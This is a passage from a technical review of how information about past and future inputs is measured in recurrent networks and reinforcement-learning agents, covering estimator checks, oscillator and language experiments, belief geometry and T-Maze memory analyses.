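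For PID, Riedl and Rosas recommend checking that the software reproduces known results for copying, XOR and AND, and for a case where MMI and the definition of Bertschinger et al. give different answers. For time series, they also recommend comparing the estimates with those from the same series after shuffling it in whole blocks, which keeps the short-range order within each block.

Shuffling the data makes the true value zero, so it tests an estimator only at zero. In a test by Foresti and colleagues, pairs of raw digit images were related only by their brightness. MINE had no error when the images were unrelated, but it was wrong by 3.3 bits when the true value was 7.2 bits. Tests with known answers therefore have to cover the values the researcher expects to find.

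Held-out data should consist of whole sequences. Neighbouring states in one sequence are often almost identical, so a random split by time step would put near-copies of the training states into the test set. One group of sequences trains the critic, another decides when to stop, and a third provides the reported lower bound. Neighbouring states also add little independent evidence, so taking one state from each sequence avoids overstating the sample size.

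The last check is to plot the estimate against sample size, using separate subsets. Sampling with replacement is unsuitable because it creates exact duplicates, which can look like strong dependence. If the curve has levelled off well below log2 K, the estimate may be close to the true value. If the curve is still rising, the estimate is at best a lower bound. If it follows log2 K as the batches grow, the researcher has measured the ceiling and should either report only that lower bound or repeat the measurement with more noise.

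## What has been measured in networks trained to predict sequences?

Dong and colleagues ran an early direct test of how efficiently trained recurrent networks use their memory. Networks trained without noise fell short of the best possible trade-off between information about the past and information about the future, while networks trained with noise on their states came close to it. Later studies have measured related quantities in language models, in reservoirs of fixed random units and in networks that track beliefs. These studies used different networks and measures, so none replicates the original result.

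### A damped oscillator with a known frontier

The inputs were the positions x_t of a particle on a damped spring whose velocity v_t receives random pushes:

x_(t+1) = x_t + v_t Δt

v_(t+1) = (1 − ΓΔt) v_t − ω² x_t Δt + ξ_t √(DΔt).

Here ξ_t is standard Gaussian noise, and the constants are Γ = 20, ω = 3π, D = 1,000 and Δt = 0.01667. The positions are jointly Gaussian, so the formula of Chechik and colleagues gives the exact frontier. Combining the two equations shows that each position depends only on the previous two and new noise. With these constants, the last two positions carry about 3.5 bits of information about the entire future, which is the most that any network seeing only positions can have. The estimators' 18-step windows therefore miss none of the predictive information.

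Dong and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 32 units. Every training batch contained newly generated sequences, so overfitting to a small dataset cannot explain the results. They trained some networks without noise and added Gaussian noise to the states only afterwards, for the measurement. They trained the others with Gaussian noise between the state and the output. Varying the noise level moved each network design along a curve on the information plane.

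The curves of the networks trained without noise were well away from the frontier. Those of the noise-trained networks were close to it, and at the same noise level these networks held more information about both the past and the future. LSTMs were less efficient than the simpler designs. This surprised Dong and colleagues, who suggest that LSTMs may be harder to optimise. The measurement also leaves out the LSTM's cell state, so an LSTM's curve covers less of its recurrent state than a plain network's curve does.

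### Could the estimates have produced the gap?

An estimator that missed some future information would make an efficient network seem inefficient. Dong and colleagues therefore tested their estimators on the optimal Gaussian encoders, whose information they could calculate, and the estimates matched the true values. InfoNCE had less bias and variance than two other critics, and it measured future information better than a bound based on a predictive model. For past information, the upper and lower bounds converged as batch size increased.

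An estimation error could explain the gap only if it mainly affected the networks trained without noise. The networks trained with noise had the same designs and were measured with the same estimators, and they came close to the frontier. Some error is possible because the optimal encoders are linear, and a trained network's code may be harder for a critic to read.

The training objective made little difference. Dong and colleagues also trained networks with a contrastive loss, which trains a network to identify the true input up to 30 steps ahead, and these networks had similar curves. This is a weak test, because a state that predicts the oscillator's next position as well as possible already contains the information needed to predict later positions. Dong and colleagues expect contrastive training to help more on streams with longer dependencies. Dropout, which switches off random units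 during training, reduced the information in the states but moved the networks along the same curve as adding noise did.

### Noise that a network never trained with

Adding noise after training puts a code at a disadvantage if the network was not trained to withstand noise. Suppose a network receives two independent numbers at each step. One is the latest value of the Gaussian stream whose successive values have a correlation of 0.9, and the other is a new random number that carries no information about the future. The network stores each number in a separate unit. If a researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the result depends on the scale of each unit.

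| Spread of predictive unit | Spread of random unit | Past information (bits) | Future information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.98 |

Both networks store the same two numbers and can make the same predictions, but the first looks much less efficient. Training favors the second arrangement only when noise is added, because noise obscures larger activations less.

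The gap must come from the states rather than the network's output layer, because mutual information does not depend on how well that layer handles noise.

The noise-trained networks address part of the objection by showing that 32 units can represent the oscillator efficiently, so the gap comes from how the other networks were trained, not from a limit of the design. They do not show that the other networks had stored more irrelevant history, although Dong and colleagues describe the result that way. An exact real-valued state has unlimited information about the past even if it holds only the last two positions. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that ordinary training does not arrange a state so that its predictive content survives noise best.

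### The comparison with the retina

Dong and colleagues chose the oscillator because Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, had displayed the same motion to salamander retinas. Groups of ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, carried nearly as much information about the stimulus's future as was possible given how much they retained about its past. A later review, *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, calls the retina "impressively close to the information-theoretic limit". The cells also carried information about their own future activity, and the 2015 paper shows that downstream neurons could compress this information further.

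Dong and colleagues concluded that recurrent networks, unlike biological systems, are suboptimal at extracting predictive information. I think this contrast is too strong. Spiking neurons are noisy, so the retina's closest counterpart is a network trained with noise, and those networks also came close to the frontier. The two studies also measured different things, since Palmer and colleagues analysed selected groups of cells and Dong and colleagues analysed a network's whole output vector.

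### Sketches and small datasets

To see whether the result extends beyond the oscillator, Dong and colleagues trained LSTMs with 512 units on drawings of sheep, each encoded as a sequence of pen positions with a marker for whether the pen touched the paper. Nobody knows the frontier for such data, so the experiment can compare networks with each other but cannot measure how far any of them is from it. Noise-trained networks again held more information about the future for a given amount of information about the past. Their held-out likelihood was similar to that of networks trained without noise and varied less between runs.

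When the training set contained only 100 drawings, future information levelled off once the networks held about 4 nats (5.8 bits) of information about the past. The estimators could measure up to 14 bits of past information and 12 bits of future information, so their limits did not cause the plateau. All the networks eventually overfitted, but the noisier ones did so later. Networks with about 4 nats of past information produced the drawings that looked best, and those with much more or much less tended to produce nonsense.

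In a second test, Dong and colleagues trained a separate network on sketches of each of 11 kinds of object, then classified new sketches according to which network gave them the highest probability. With 100 training sketches per class, noise improved the likelihood of new sketches. With 5,000, noise no longer helped much, but it could remove a large part of the information in the state without a noticeable loss in performance. Noise also improved classification at most dataset sizes, and the best noise level was lower for larger datasets.

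These benefits may come from regularisation, since noise prevents a network from relying on fine details of a small training set. They do not require the state to be near an information-theoretic optimum. Dong and colleagues do not settle when limiting information about the past is useful.

### How much memory does language need?

*Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference* (Hahn and Futrell, 2019) introduced a way to estimate the frontier for real data. One LSTM reads 15 words and produces a noisy vector, and another predicts the next 15 words from that vector alone. Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times an upper bound on the information the vector holds about the past, where λ corresponds to 1/β in the information bottleneck. Repeating this with many values of λ traces out a curve.

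They first tested the method on streams with known frontiers. On the Even Process, in which 1s come in runs of even length, the estimated curve was close to the true one, while the counting method of Still and colleagues did much worse with its short windows. On a stream with three causal states, the vectors formed three clusters at λ = 0.25, and two of those clusters merged at λ = 0.6, as the theory predicts.

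A harder test used 15 random symbols, each with three possible values, followed by an exact copy. This stream has about 14 million causal states, one for each possible 15-symbol sequence. After training on 3 million examples, the method predicted the copies almost perfectly but overestimated the memory needed. With 6 million examples, its memory estimate was also close to correct. The networks had therefore learned an encoding rule that worked for sequences they had never seen.

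Hahn and Futrell then applied the method to text in five languages, keeping the 10,000 most frequent words and replacing the others with their parts of speech. The table gives the value that future information rises towards in the fitted curves, converted to bits.

| Language | Corpus size (million words) | Fitted ceiling on future information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Arabic | 1.0 | 4.2 |
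| Russian | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Chinese | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Japanese | 2.0 | 6.5 |

The estimated past information reached about 60 nats (87 bits), more than ten times the highest values of future information. At low memory, future information grew roughly in proportion to past information, but near its upper limit, each small improvement in predicting a sentence required much more memory.

In the fitted curves, past information grows without limit as λ approaches zero, and Hahn and Futrell suggest that language may have infinite statistical complexity. The experiment cannot establish this because fifteen words from a vocabulary of 10,000 contain at most about 200 bits, so the true curve for these windows must stop at a finite value. The estimate of future information can also be too high or too low, because it is the difference between two models' prediction losses. Comparisons between the languages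 are unreliable because the corpora differ in size and type of text.

These networks were trained to balance memory against prediction, so the curves describe language rather than ordinary language models. They show that a language model with far more information about the past than about the future may be close to the best possible trade-off.

### When the latest input already carries the past

A state can also hold information about an earlier input without having stored it. In *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026) analyse when training leads a network to retain information about past inputs. They extend a theory of learning by Proca et al. (2025), which covered independent inputs, to correlated ones.

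Their network reads a sequence and gives one output at the end. Under their assumptions, the task splits into independent parts, and in each part the network multiplies its old state by a number b at every step. If b is zero, the output depends only on the latest input. Suppose the correlation between inputs k steps apart is ρ^k, and the target's correlation with the input k steps before the last is λ^k (this λ is unrelated to the one in the previous experiment). Adding a small b to the best network without memory changes the loss by about b(ρ − λ). A small positive b therefore helps only if λ is greater than ρ, meaning that the target correlates more strongly with the second-to-last input than the last input does.

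In simulations with λ = 0.6, b settled at 0.6 for independent inputs and at 0.41 for ρ = 0.3. At ρ = 0.6, the network's memory grew early in training and then fell to zero. At ρ = 0.9, b settled at −0.5, so the state responded to changes between inputs instead of their level. The threshold does not depend on the length of the sequence or on correlations beyond neighbouring inputs. Fokam and colleagues report that it also held in 19 real series, including financial, weather and brain data.

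The case where b returns to zero shows that a state can hold information about a past input without any memory of it. If the inputs are Gaussian and ρ = 0.6, a state that contains only the latest input holds 0.32 bits about the previous one. A researcher who measured I(state; x_(t-1)) would find those bits even though the network had carried nothing forward. The conditional information, I(state; x_(t-1) | x_t), would correctly be zero.

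The theory depends on strong assumptions, including linear units and starting weights aligned with the task. A network with one spare dimension also adds a path that passes the current input straight to the output, and a single value of b cannot express this solution.

### Compression and generalisation in a reservoir

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether compressing a recurrent state helps a network generalise. Their reservoir had 500 units with fixed random recurrent weights. They trained a linear bottleneck that compressed the activations and a linear readout that predicted the next input from the compressed state. The inputs came from three chaotic systems with three variables each, randomly rotated into ten dimensions.

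The network fitted its training data without the bottleneck, but it needed the bottleneck to handle new rotations and systems it had never seen. The error was lowest when the bottleneck had ten units, as many as the input had dimensions, although the bottleneck's activity varied mostly along three dimensions.

To follow the bottleneck during training, Rajpal and Goodman took its three main components, V_t, and calculated

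Ψ = I(V_t; V_(t+1)) − Σ I(unit i; V_(t+1)),

with the sum running over all reservoir units. Riedl and Rosas describe the same criterion for emergence. Ψ fell early in training and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. Networks with a higher Ψ at the end tended to have a lower bottleneck loss, which is the information V_t holds about the reservoir minus the information it holds about the next input.

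The loss is hard to interpret. V_t is a linear function of the reservoir's activity, and the published method adds no noise to it, so the size of the loss, and perhaps its rise and fall, may depend on numerical precision.

The reservoir's weights never change, so for the same inputs its state holds the same information before and after training. Training changes only which summary the bottleneck extracts from that state, so neither measure shows that the recurrent state became more compressed.

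The follow-up paper *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) added controls in which the network had to predict shuffled targets or targets from another sequence. Ψ fell early in these networks too, but it did not recover. The early fall therefore does not depend on learning the task, although the earlier paper had called it a memorisation phase. With the correct targets, Ψ passed its minimum by about epoch 10 and had completed half of its later rise by about epoch 40.

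By the end of training, Ψ had risen about 115 nats more with the correct targets than in the controls. Three numbers cannot plausibly become that much better at predicting their own next values, so most of the gain must come from the single-unit terms. The bottleneck seems to shift towards summaries whose future no single unit predicts well. Ψ stays negative throughout training because information shared by many of the 500 units is counted many times in the sum.

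The follow-up also measured how little can be inferred from the bottleneck about the reservoir's settings, such as its leak rate and input scale. A score of 0 means as much can be inferred from the bottleneck as from the reservoir's own activity, and 1 means nothing can. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.96, and half of that rise had occurred by epoch 8. It reached about 0.85 in the controls, so part of this invariance to the settings appears even without a learnable task.

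The experiments support the claim that this design needs a bottleneck to generalise, but they do not establish a general link between compression and generalisation. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews examples of non-recurrent networks that compress their inputs but generalise badly, and others that generalise well without compressing. Rajpal and Goodman also leave open whether a network could generalise without a high Ψ.

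### Partial information decomposition in a memory network

*Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* applied partial information decomposition (PID) to Hopfield networks, which store fixed patterns. Each unit repeatedly updates its value according to the others until the network settles, ideally on a stored pattern. The two sources in the decomposition were the signal a unit receives from the rest of the network and the unit's correct value, and the target was the unit's output.

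In networks of 500 units trained with the classical rule, redundancy was high when the number of patterns was below about 0.14 times the number of units. Above that limit, recall failed and information unique to the recurrent signal replaced the redundancy.

This nearly restates accuracy. During recall, the recurrent signal alone determines the output, so under any non-negative definition of PID, the redundancy equals the mutual information between the output and the correct value. That mutual information is high exactly when recall is good. The study used the shared exclusions definition, under which the equality may not hold exactly.

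The study then trained each unit to maximise redundancy. Networks of 100 units could store about 159 patterns, compared with about 14 under the classical rule. Maximising the ordinary mutual information between the output and the correct value gave about 162, so the improvement does not depend on PID. Networks trained to maximise redundancy minus synergy stored no patterns.

The experiment does not measure how much a recurrent network stores, receives or computes at each step, because these sources are not the old state and the new input, and the patterns are not sequences.

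### Beliefs as positions in a state

A belief is a list of probabilities, so it can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Each history of a stream with hidden states corresponds to one such point, and together the points form the stream's belief geometry. In the alarm example, starting from even odds, the probability that the regime with more frequent alarms will be active at the next step is 0.74 after one alarm and 0.78 after two. A researcher can test whether a linear function of a network's activations gives these numbers.

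A recurrent network that predicts the next symbol perfectly must also hold what it needs to predict the whole future, as *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) notes. But a linear decoder may be unable to read the belief, since the network could hold the same information in another form. One reason a linear form would be convenient is that the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows.

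Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers trained only to predict the next symbol in a stream. One stream came from a source with three hidden states, and the beliefs about which state it is in form a fractal inside a triangle. For each architecture, a fixed linear map with an offset turned the activations into a close copy of this fractal. The same test on untrained networks gave large errors, so the architecture alone did not produce the geometry.

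Two other streams require infinitely many ordinary hidden states to generate. The mathematics of a single quantum bit describes one of them with a few numbers, and the other needs a more general theory. The networks' activations matched these compact descriptions too, even though the networks are ordinary programs.

A next-symbol forecast can contain less information than a belief. In the stream that repeats 0011, the next input is 1 after both 00 and 01, but the input after that is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) therefore distinguishes the belief from the next-symbol probabilities, which can be calculated from the belief. Finding those probabilities in a network's state does not show that the state also holds the belief.

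*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) says that networks, including recurrent ones, universally represent belief geometry linearly. Kalburge and Lengyel's results suggest a limit to this claim, because posteriors were hard to decode from their GRUs. But those GRUs were trained only to output an estimate, whereas predicting symbols requires probabilities that depend on the whole belief.

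Belief geometry also does not establish how much memory the state holds. A linear map can recover the belief from a state that also holds many irrelevant inputs, so the test does not show that the network has discarded them. The test also does not show how many bits the network uses to track a belief with only two or three dimensions. That number would again depend on the choice of noise or precision.

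## What has been measured in agents with recurrent memory?

Lambrechts and colleagues made the main direct measurement. They trained recurrent networks to act in mazes and on a simulated mountain, and estimated how much information the networks' states held about the belief. That information rose during training, and networks with more of it usually earned more reward. But the number of bits alone is not enough to tell whether an agent remembers what its decisions depend on. An agent also influences its future inputs, so the result depends on its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) as well as on the target the researcher chooses.

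### Four targets in one maze

The T-Maze that Lambrechts and colleagues used is simple enough to work out exactly. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor and reaches a junction after L moves. A treasure lies either above or below the junction, and a cue on the starting square shows the agent which. From then on the agent sees only "corridor" or "junction". Finding the treasure gives a reward of 4, and a wrong turn or a bump into a wall gives a reward of −0.1. The best policy is to walk right and then turn the way the cue indicated.

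For L = 50, there are 51 squares and two possible layouts, so there are 102 situations. The best policy visits them all equally often, and the agent can always know which one it is in. The belief therefore has an entropy of log2 102 ≈ 6.67 bits, with 1 bit for the cue and log2 51 ≈ 5.67 bits for the position. The latest observation provides only about 0.30 bits, so the rest must come from memory.

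The belief is only one possible target. The table gives the most information any state could hold about four targets under the best policy.

| Target | Maximum (bits) | Does the cue matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 6.67 | Yes |
| Values of the four actions | 5.69 | Only at the junction |
| Future observations | 5.67 | No |
| Best current action | 0.16 | Only at the junction |

The value of an action is the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Each step of delay reduces a reward by 2%, so the value of walking right is 1.46 at the start and 3.92 one step before the junction. A network therefore needs information about the agent's position to output correct values. It doesn't need this information to choose actions, because the agent can keep walking right until it sees the junction.

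Predicting future observations requires the agent's position but not the cue, because the squares above and below the junction produce the same observation whether or not they contain the treasure. If the target is future observations, the cue therefore counts as non-predictive memory, even though this one bit determines whether the agent finds the treasure.

The networks also receive the agent's last action as an input. If future inputs include these actions, the cue counts as predictive again, because it determines which way the agent will turn.

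### Predictions that an agent makes true

Suppose an agent sets a switch to one of two positions at each step and then observes the position it chose. If it picks the first position by a fair coin toss and keeps it forever, consecutive observations share 1 bit of information. If it tosses the coin again at every step, they share none. The environment is the same in both cases, so the predictive information depends on the agent's policy.

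An agent can hold information about the future that is absent from the past. If it tosses the coin one step early and stores the result, its state holds 1 bit about the next observation and 0 bits about past inputs. Subtracting the first quantity from the second gives −1 bit of non-predictive information.

Conditioning on the action, as on other future inputs, removes this predictability that the agent itself causes. Once the action is known, the stored coin toss gives no further information about the next observation.

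Still (2007), in *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning*, instead measures how much the state s and the action a together reveal about future observations z. The chain rule divides this total:

I(s, a; z) = I(a; z) + I(s; z | a).

With the switch, the total is 1 bit under either policy, and all of it comes from the action.

Still's method looks for the state encoding and policy that maximise this total, minus a penalty for the information that the state and the action each carry about the history. The best policy favours actions whose results the state predicts well, which Still calls control, and actions whose results differ from the average, which Still calls exploration. An agent that always produced the same observation could predict it perfectly but would gain no predictive information, because there would be no uncertainty to remove. Exploration remains even when the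 best policy is deterministic, so it does not require random actions.

In this theory the causal states also depend on the policy. In the T-Maze, two histories can reach the same corridor square after different cues, "up" and "down". If the agent keeps walking right, both histories lead to the same future observations, so they belong to the same causal state. If it walks back to the start, it sees the cue again, so they belong to different causal states. The theory covers one decision at a time and leaves the planning of consecutive actions to later work. It also assumes that the state and action are independent once the history is known, which rules out the stored coin toss.

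*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) applies the chain rule in the other order. With S as the observation, A as the action and S′ as the outcome,

I(S, A; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(A; S′ | S).

It interprets I(S; S′) as the environment's passive predictability and I(A; S′ | S) as the agent's causal contribution. These labels can be misleading. When the agent with the switch repeats its last observation, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, although the action alone sets the outcome.

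Directed information, which Massey proposed in 1990, extends the conditional term over time. At each step it measures the information that all actions so far provide about the next observation, given the observations so far. This leaves out the influence of observations on later actions. But it is also zero for the agent that repeats itself, because earlier observations determine each of that agent's actions.

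A researcher can measure an action's effect only if the actions vary in ways that the past does not explain. In the T-Maze, an agent with the best policy always receives a reward of 4 at the junction, so its state cannot provide any information about the reward. If the researcher picks the turn by coin toss, a state that stores the cue provides 1 bit about the reward once the turn is known, because the cue determines which turn is correct.

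An agent that updates a belief must similarly distinguish its own actions from its observations. If it decides to go up by tossing a coin, it should not conclude that the treasure is probably up. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) therefore treats the agent's past actions as interventions. The agent learns from the observations that follow an action, but does not treat its own choice as evidence about the environment.

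### Information that is worth having

Tishby and Polani (2011), in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, call information about the future valuable if it affects the reward an agent can obtain. The agent can ignore other information about the future without losing reward. Maximising information about the future is equivalent to maximising reward only in special cases, such as when an environment's transition probabilities are exponential in its rewards.

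Tishby and Polani also measure the information that an agent and its environment process from the current step onward. At each step they add two terms: how far the environment's response departs from a prior expectation, and how much information the agent needs to select its next action. In the T-Maze, if the prior is the agent's overall frequency of each action, the best policy needs an average of 0.16 bits per decision, the same as in the table. They develop the theory for agents without memory that can see the full state of the environment, but they expect it to carry over to agents with memory.

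### Recurrent Q-learning and beliefs

Lambrechts and colleagues trained their networks with recurrent Q-learning. The network estimates the value of each action from the history of actions and observations. Training moves each estimate towards the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of its best next action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that during training it chose a random action 20% of the time.

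The study compared five recurrent designs: LSTMs, GRUs, minimal gated units (MGUs) and two bistable cells intended for long-lasting memory (BRC and nBRC). Each had a hidden state size of 32 and was trained four times in each environment. At intervals during training, the study sampled states and beliefs from random time steps and estimated the mutual information between them with the critic-based estimator MINE.

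Besides the original T-Maze, they used one in which 30% of moves went in a random direction, and two versions of a Mountain Hike. In the hike, the agent moves across a two-dimensional landscape and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. The reward is its altitude relative to the summit, which is negative, so the agent should reach the top quickly while staying on the ridges. In the harder version, the agent faces one of four directions without knowing which. Exact beliefs are intractable here, so they approximated each belief with a set of sampled positions and gave the whole set to the critic.

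| Environment | Linear correlation of return and information | Rank correlation | Linear correlation within single designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, L = 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| T-Maze, L = 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.36 to 0.69 |
| T-Maze, L = 50, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.43 to 0.74 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 to 0.67 |

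The correlations pool measurements from different stages of training, so anything that grows as a network learns would correlate with return (the total discounted reward). They therefore do not show that more information about the belief causes better decisions. Comparisons between designs give that causal claim some support, since designs that performed poorly in an environment, such as the LSTM in the T-Mazes, also tended to have less of this information.

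The amount of information about the belief also depends on the policy that produces the histories. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this in GRUs by replacing between 0% and 100% of the actions with exploratory ones at measurement time. The information rose during training whatever the share of exploratory actions, even at 100%, but it fell as that share increased. The researchers suggest that the networks generalised because they had trained on varied histories and because estimating values requires a richer summary of the history than choosing the best action does.

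### What five bits can hide

In the T-Maze with L = 50, no network with less than 5 bits of information about the belief reached the best return. This does not make 5 bits a minimum memory requirement, and having 5 bits is not sufficient to reach the best return either.

A state that encodes the position exactly and nothing about the cue holds 5.67 bits, so it would pass the 5-bit mark. But an agent with that state would have to guess at the junction, so its expected return would be about 0.71, compared with 1.46 for the best policy.

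A hand-built agent could reach the best return with a state that takes only four values, which record the cue and whether the agent is at the junction. This state holds about 1.14 bits about the belief. The trained networks probably held more because Q-learning trained them to output Q-values, which depend on the position. Even Q-values may not require the exact position. With L = 100, the minimum among networks with the best return was again about 5 bits, although the position had an entropy of 6.66 bits.

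The highest estimates, about 6.5 bits for L = 50, are more informative than the 5-bit mark. Since the position accounts for at most 5.67 bits, a state with 6.5 bits must hold at least 0.8 bits about the cue on average. For L = 100, the estimates reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits, which implies only about 0.3 bits about the cue. Both conclusions assume that the estimates are accurate, which MINE does not guarantee.

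The total can be nearly perfect even if the network loses the cue when the agent needs it. If a network lost the cue on reaching the junction but held it everywhere else, its agent would have to guess, yet its information would fall by only 1/51 of a bit, from 6.67 to 6.65 bits, because the junction is one of 51 equally frequent squares.

A researcher can avoid this problem by measuring information about the cue using only states recorded at the junction. The maximum is then 1 bit, and a network that had lost the cue would score 0. Mixing time steps also makes position seem more important than it is. Under the best policy, position equals the number of moves so far, so at any fixed time step the belief has an entropy of only 1 bit.

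### Irrelevant information that falls but does not disappear

The belief may include variables that have no effect on reward. Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four such variables to the environments. Each took a random Gaussian step at every time step, and the agent received a noisy observation of it.

As GRU agents trained in the T-Maze, their state came to hold more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant variables. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best policy. With four irrelevant variables, the state still held more information about them than about the maze. Most other network designs showed the same trends, but the BRC's state did not lose information about irrelevant variables even when there was only one. With four, neither the LSTM nor the BRC came close to the best return.

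Lambrechts and colleagues attribute the large amount of irrelevant information to the high entropy of the added variables, but much of it may come from the latest observation rather than from memory. After enough steps, the best estimate of such a variable is about 38% of the previous estimate plus 62% of the new observation. At the 25th step, the latest observation provides about 3 bits of information about the estimate of one variable, or about 12 bits for four, which is more than the 6.67 bits in the whole relevant belief. A network could therefore hold more irrelevant than relevant information just because its latest input affects its state. Conditioning on the latest observation would show how much irrelevant history the network had stored.

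### Values and actions need different information

Many reinforcement-learning agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. (This critic is unrelated to the critics that estimate mutual information.) Lambrechts and colleagues expected their findings to extend to such agents. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about this, although its agents were not recurrent.

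One study compared agents whose actor and critic shared a representation of the observation with agents whose actor and critic had separate ones. The table gives the change in information from shared to separate representations for one algorithm on a set of video games.

| Information measured | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| About which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| About future reward | +37% | +41% |
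| Between consecutive representations | −96% | +324% |
| From two consecutive representations about the action between them | +23% | −48% |

The information that one representation held about the next fell almost to zero in the actor but rose substantially in the critic. Analyzing only the actor would therefore make the agent's internal state seem less predictive than analyzing only the critic would.

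Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs only two representations, one for "accept" and one for "reject". If defects occur independently, knowing the current decision doesn't help predict the next one. A recurrent actor sometimes has to keep more information. In the T-Maze, for example, it has to remember the cue until it reaches the junction.

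They also prove an upper limit on how much performance the actor loses on new levels. The limit grows with the amount of information the actor has about which training level it is in. Information that merely identifies a training level can therefore encourage overfitting, but the limit does not show how much performance an agent will lose.

### Predictive information as a training objective

Researchers have also used predictive information to train agents. *Higher coordination with less control* (2009) derives a rule that changes an agent's policy, without external reward, to increase the mutual information between consecutive sensor readings. According to the paper, this quantity does not come close to the full predictive information, because an agent's sensor readings usually depend on more than the reading just before.

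*Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) kept the ordinary reward and added prediction as a second training task. An encoder turns recent images and the actions that follow them into a representation Z. Training increases Z's information about future images and rewards, and penalises the rest of its information about the encoder's inputs. The penalised information corresponds to non-predictive information, except that the inputs include future actions.

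Because Z depends on actions the agent has not yet chosen, it cannot serve as the agent's state. It affects the agent indirectly, through image-processing layers shared by the prediction task and the rest of the agent. On several of nine simulated control tasks, the agents needed fewer interactions to learn than other methods available at the time, and they at least matched those methods on the rest. On a task where a two-legged cheetah has to run, they scored 460 after 100,000 steps, compared with 344 for the best competing method.

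In the cheetah task, Z held about 947 nats (1,366 bits) of non-predictive information with no penalty and almost none with the strongest penalty. The best agent's Z held about 6 nats (9 bits). Some compression improved learning, but too much harmed it. These figures are for an encoder that reads a fixed window of images, not for a recurrent state.

The contrastive objective showed a weakness on another task, in which the agent had to move an arm to a target that stayed still within an episode but changed position between episodes. The network could match each past with its future by the target's position alone, so its score reached the maximum while its representation omitted the arm's position. When Lee and colleagues randomly shifted the images during training, the representation included both positions. The InfoNCE estimate of a recurrent state's information about the future could likewise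 reach its maximum even if the state lacks information the agent needs for control.

### Recent work on recurrent agents

*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear recurrent network can track a belief exactly if the environment's hidden state changes deterministically. The network holds the belief's logits, the numbers that a softmax function converts into probabilities, so this theoretical result suggests looking for beliefs in that form. If the hidden state never changes, for example, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the new observation. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which a linear network can perform. When actions affect the environment, the linear update has to depend on the action.

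A linear decoder may recover the logits from an agent's state but not the probabilities, so a low score from a linear probe for probabilities does not imply that the belief is missing from the state.

Other studies measure how far back an agent's memory reaches. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) measures the demands of the task, not the contents of a network. It divides the total information that past steps provide about a transition among those steps. Each step's share is the information it adds, averaged over every order in which an observer could learn about the steps. If an outcome is the XOR of two past bits, each adds no information when learned first and 1 bit when learned last, so each receives half a bit. The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of steps that the method is practical mainly for artificial tasks.

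*Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (2025) uses a single number to summarise how far back a trained agent's memory use reaches, based on how sensitive the agent's outputs are to earlier inputs.

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses sensitivities to compare seven memory designs, including a GRU and a state space model. The researchers built two versions of each of ten games, one in which the current image shows everything the agent needs and one in which some of it is hidden. They then calculated what share of the value estimates' total sensitivity came from each part of an episode.

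In the fully visible games, the correct value depends only on the current image, but earlier images also substantially influenced the value estimates for every design and game. Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images could contaminate the recurrent state in this way and affect the agent's choices long afterwards.

These sensitivities don't measure how much information the state holds. An earlier image may repeat what the current one shows, so an agent can respond to it without holding any additional bits about the game. A state can also hold many bits about an early image that don't affect the agent's current output.

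## Does information found in a state show that the network uses it?

Information in a state is available to the network, but the network uses it only if changing it would change some later output. Researchers compute mutual information from recordings of the undisturbed network, so to test for use they must alter the state and compare the outputs. In such tests, information measures have predicted the effects of an alteration in some networks but not in others.

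### What an untrained network already holds

A recurrent network can store information about past inputs without any training. For example, suppose a single unit multiplies its old value by 0.4 and adds the new input bit. The older inputs together contribute less than 0.67 to its value, while changing the latest bit moves it by 1, so every sequence of bits leads to a different value. After ten fair bits, the unit holds 10 bits of information about the past, whatever the task.

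Measurements of past information in a trained network need a baseline from untrained networks of the same design, with several random starts, the same inputs and the same noise relative to the spread of their activations. If both hold equal amounts, the design alone can account for the total. If the trained network holds more about a particular fact, such as the cue in a maze, then training has favoured keeping it. Even then, the network may not use that fact, because it may keep it as a by-product of keeping another.

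### Two stored bits, one of them idle

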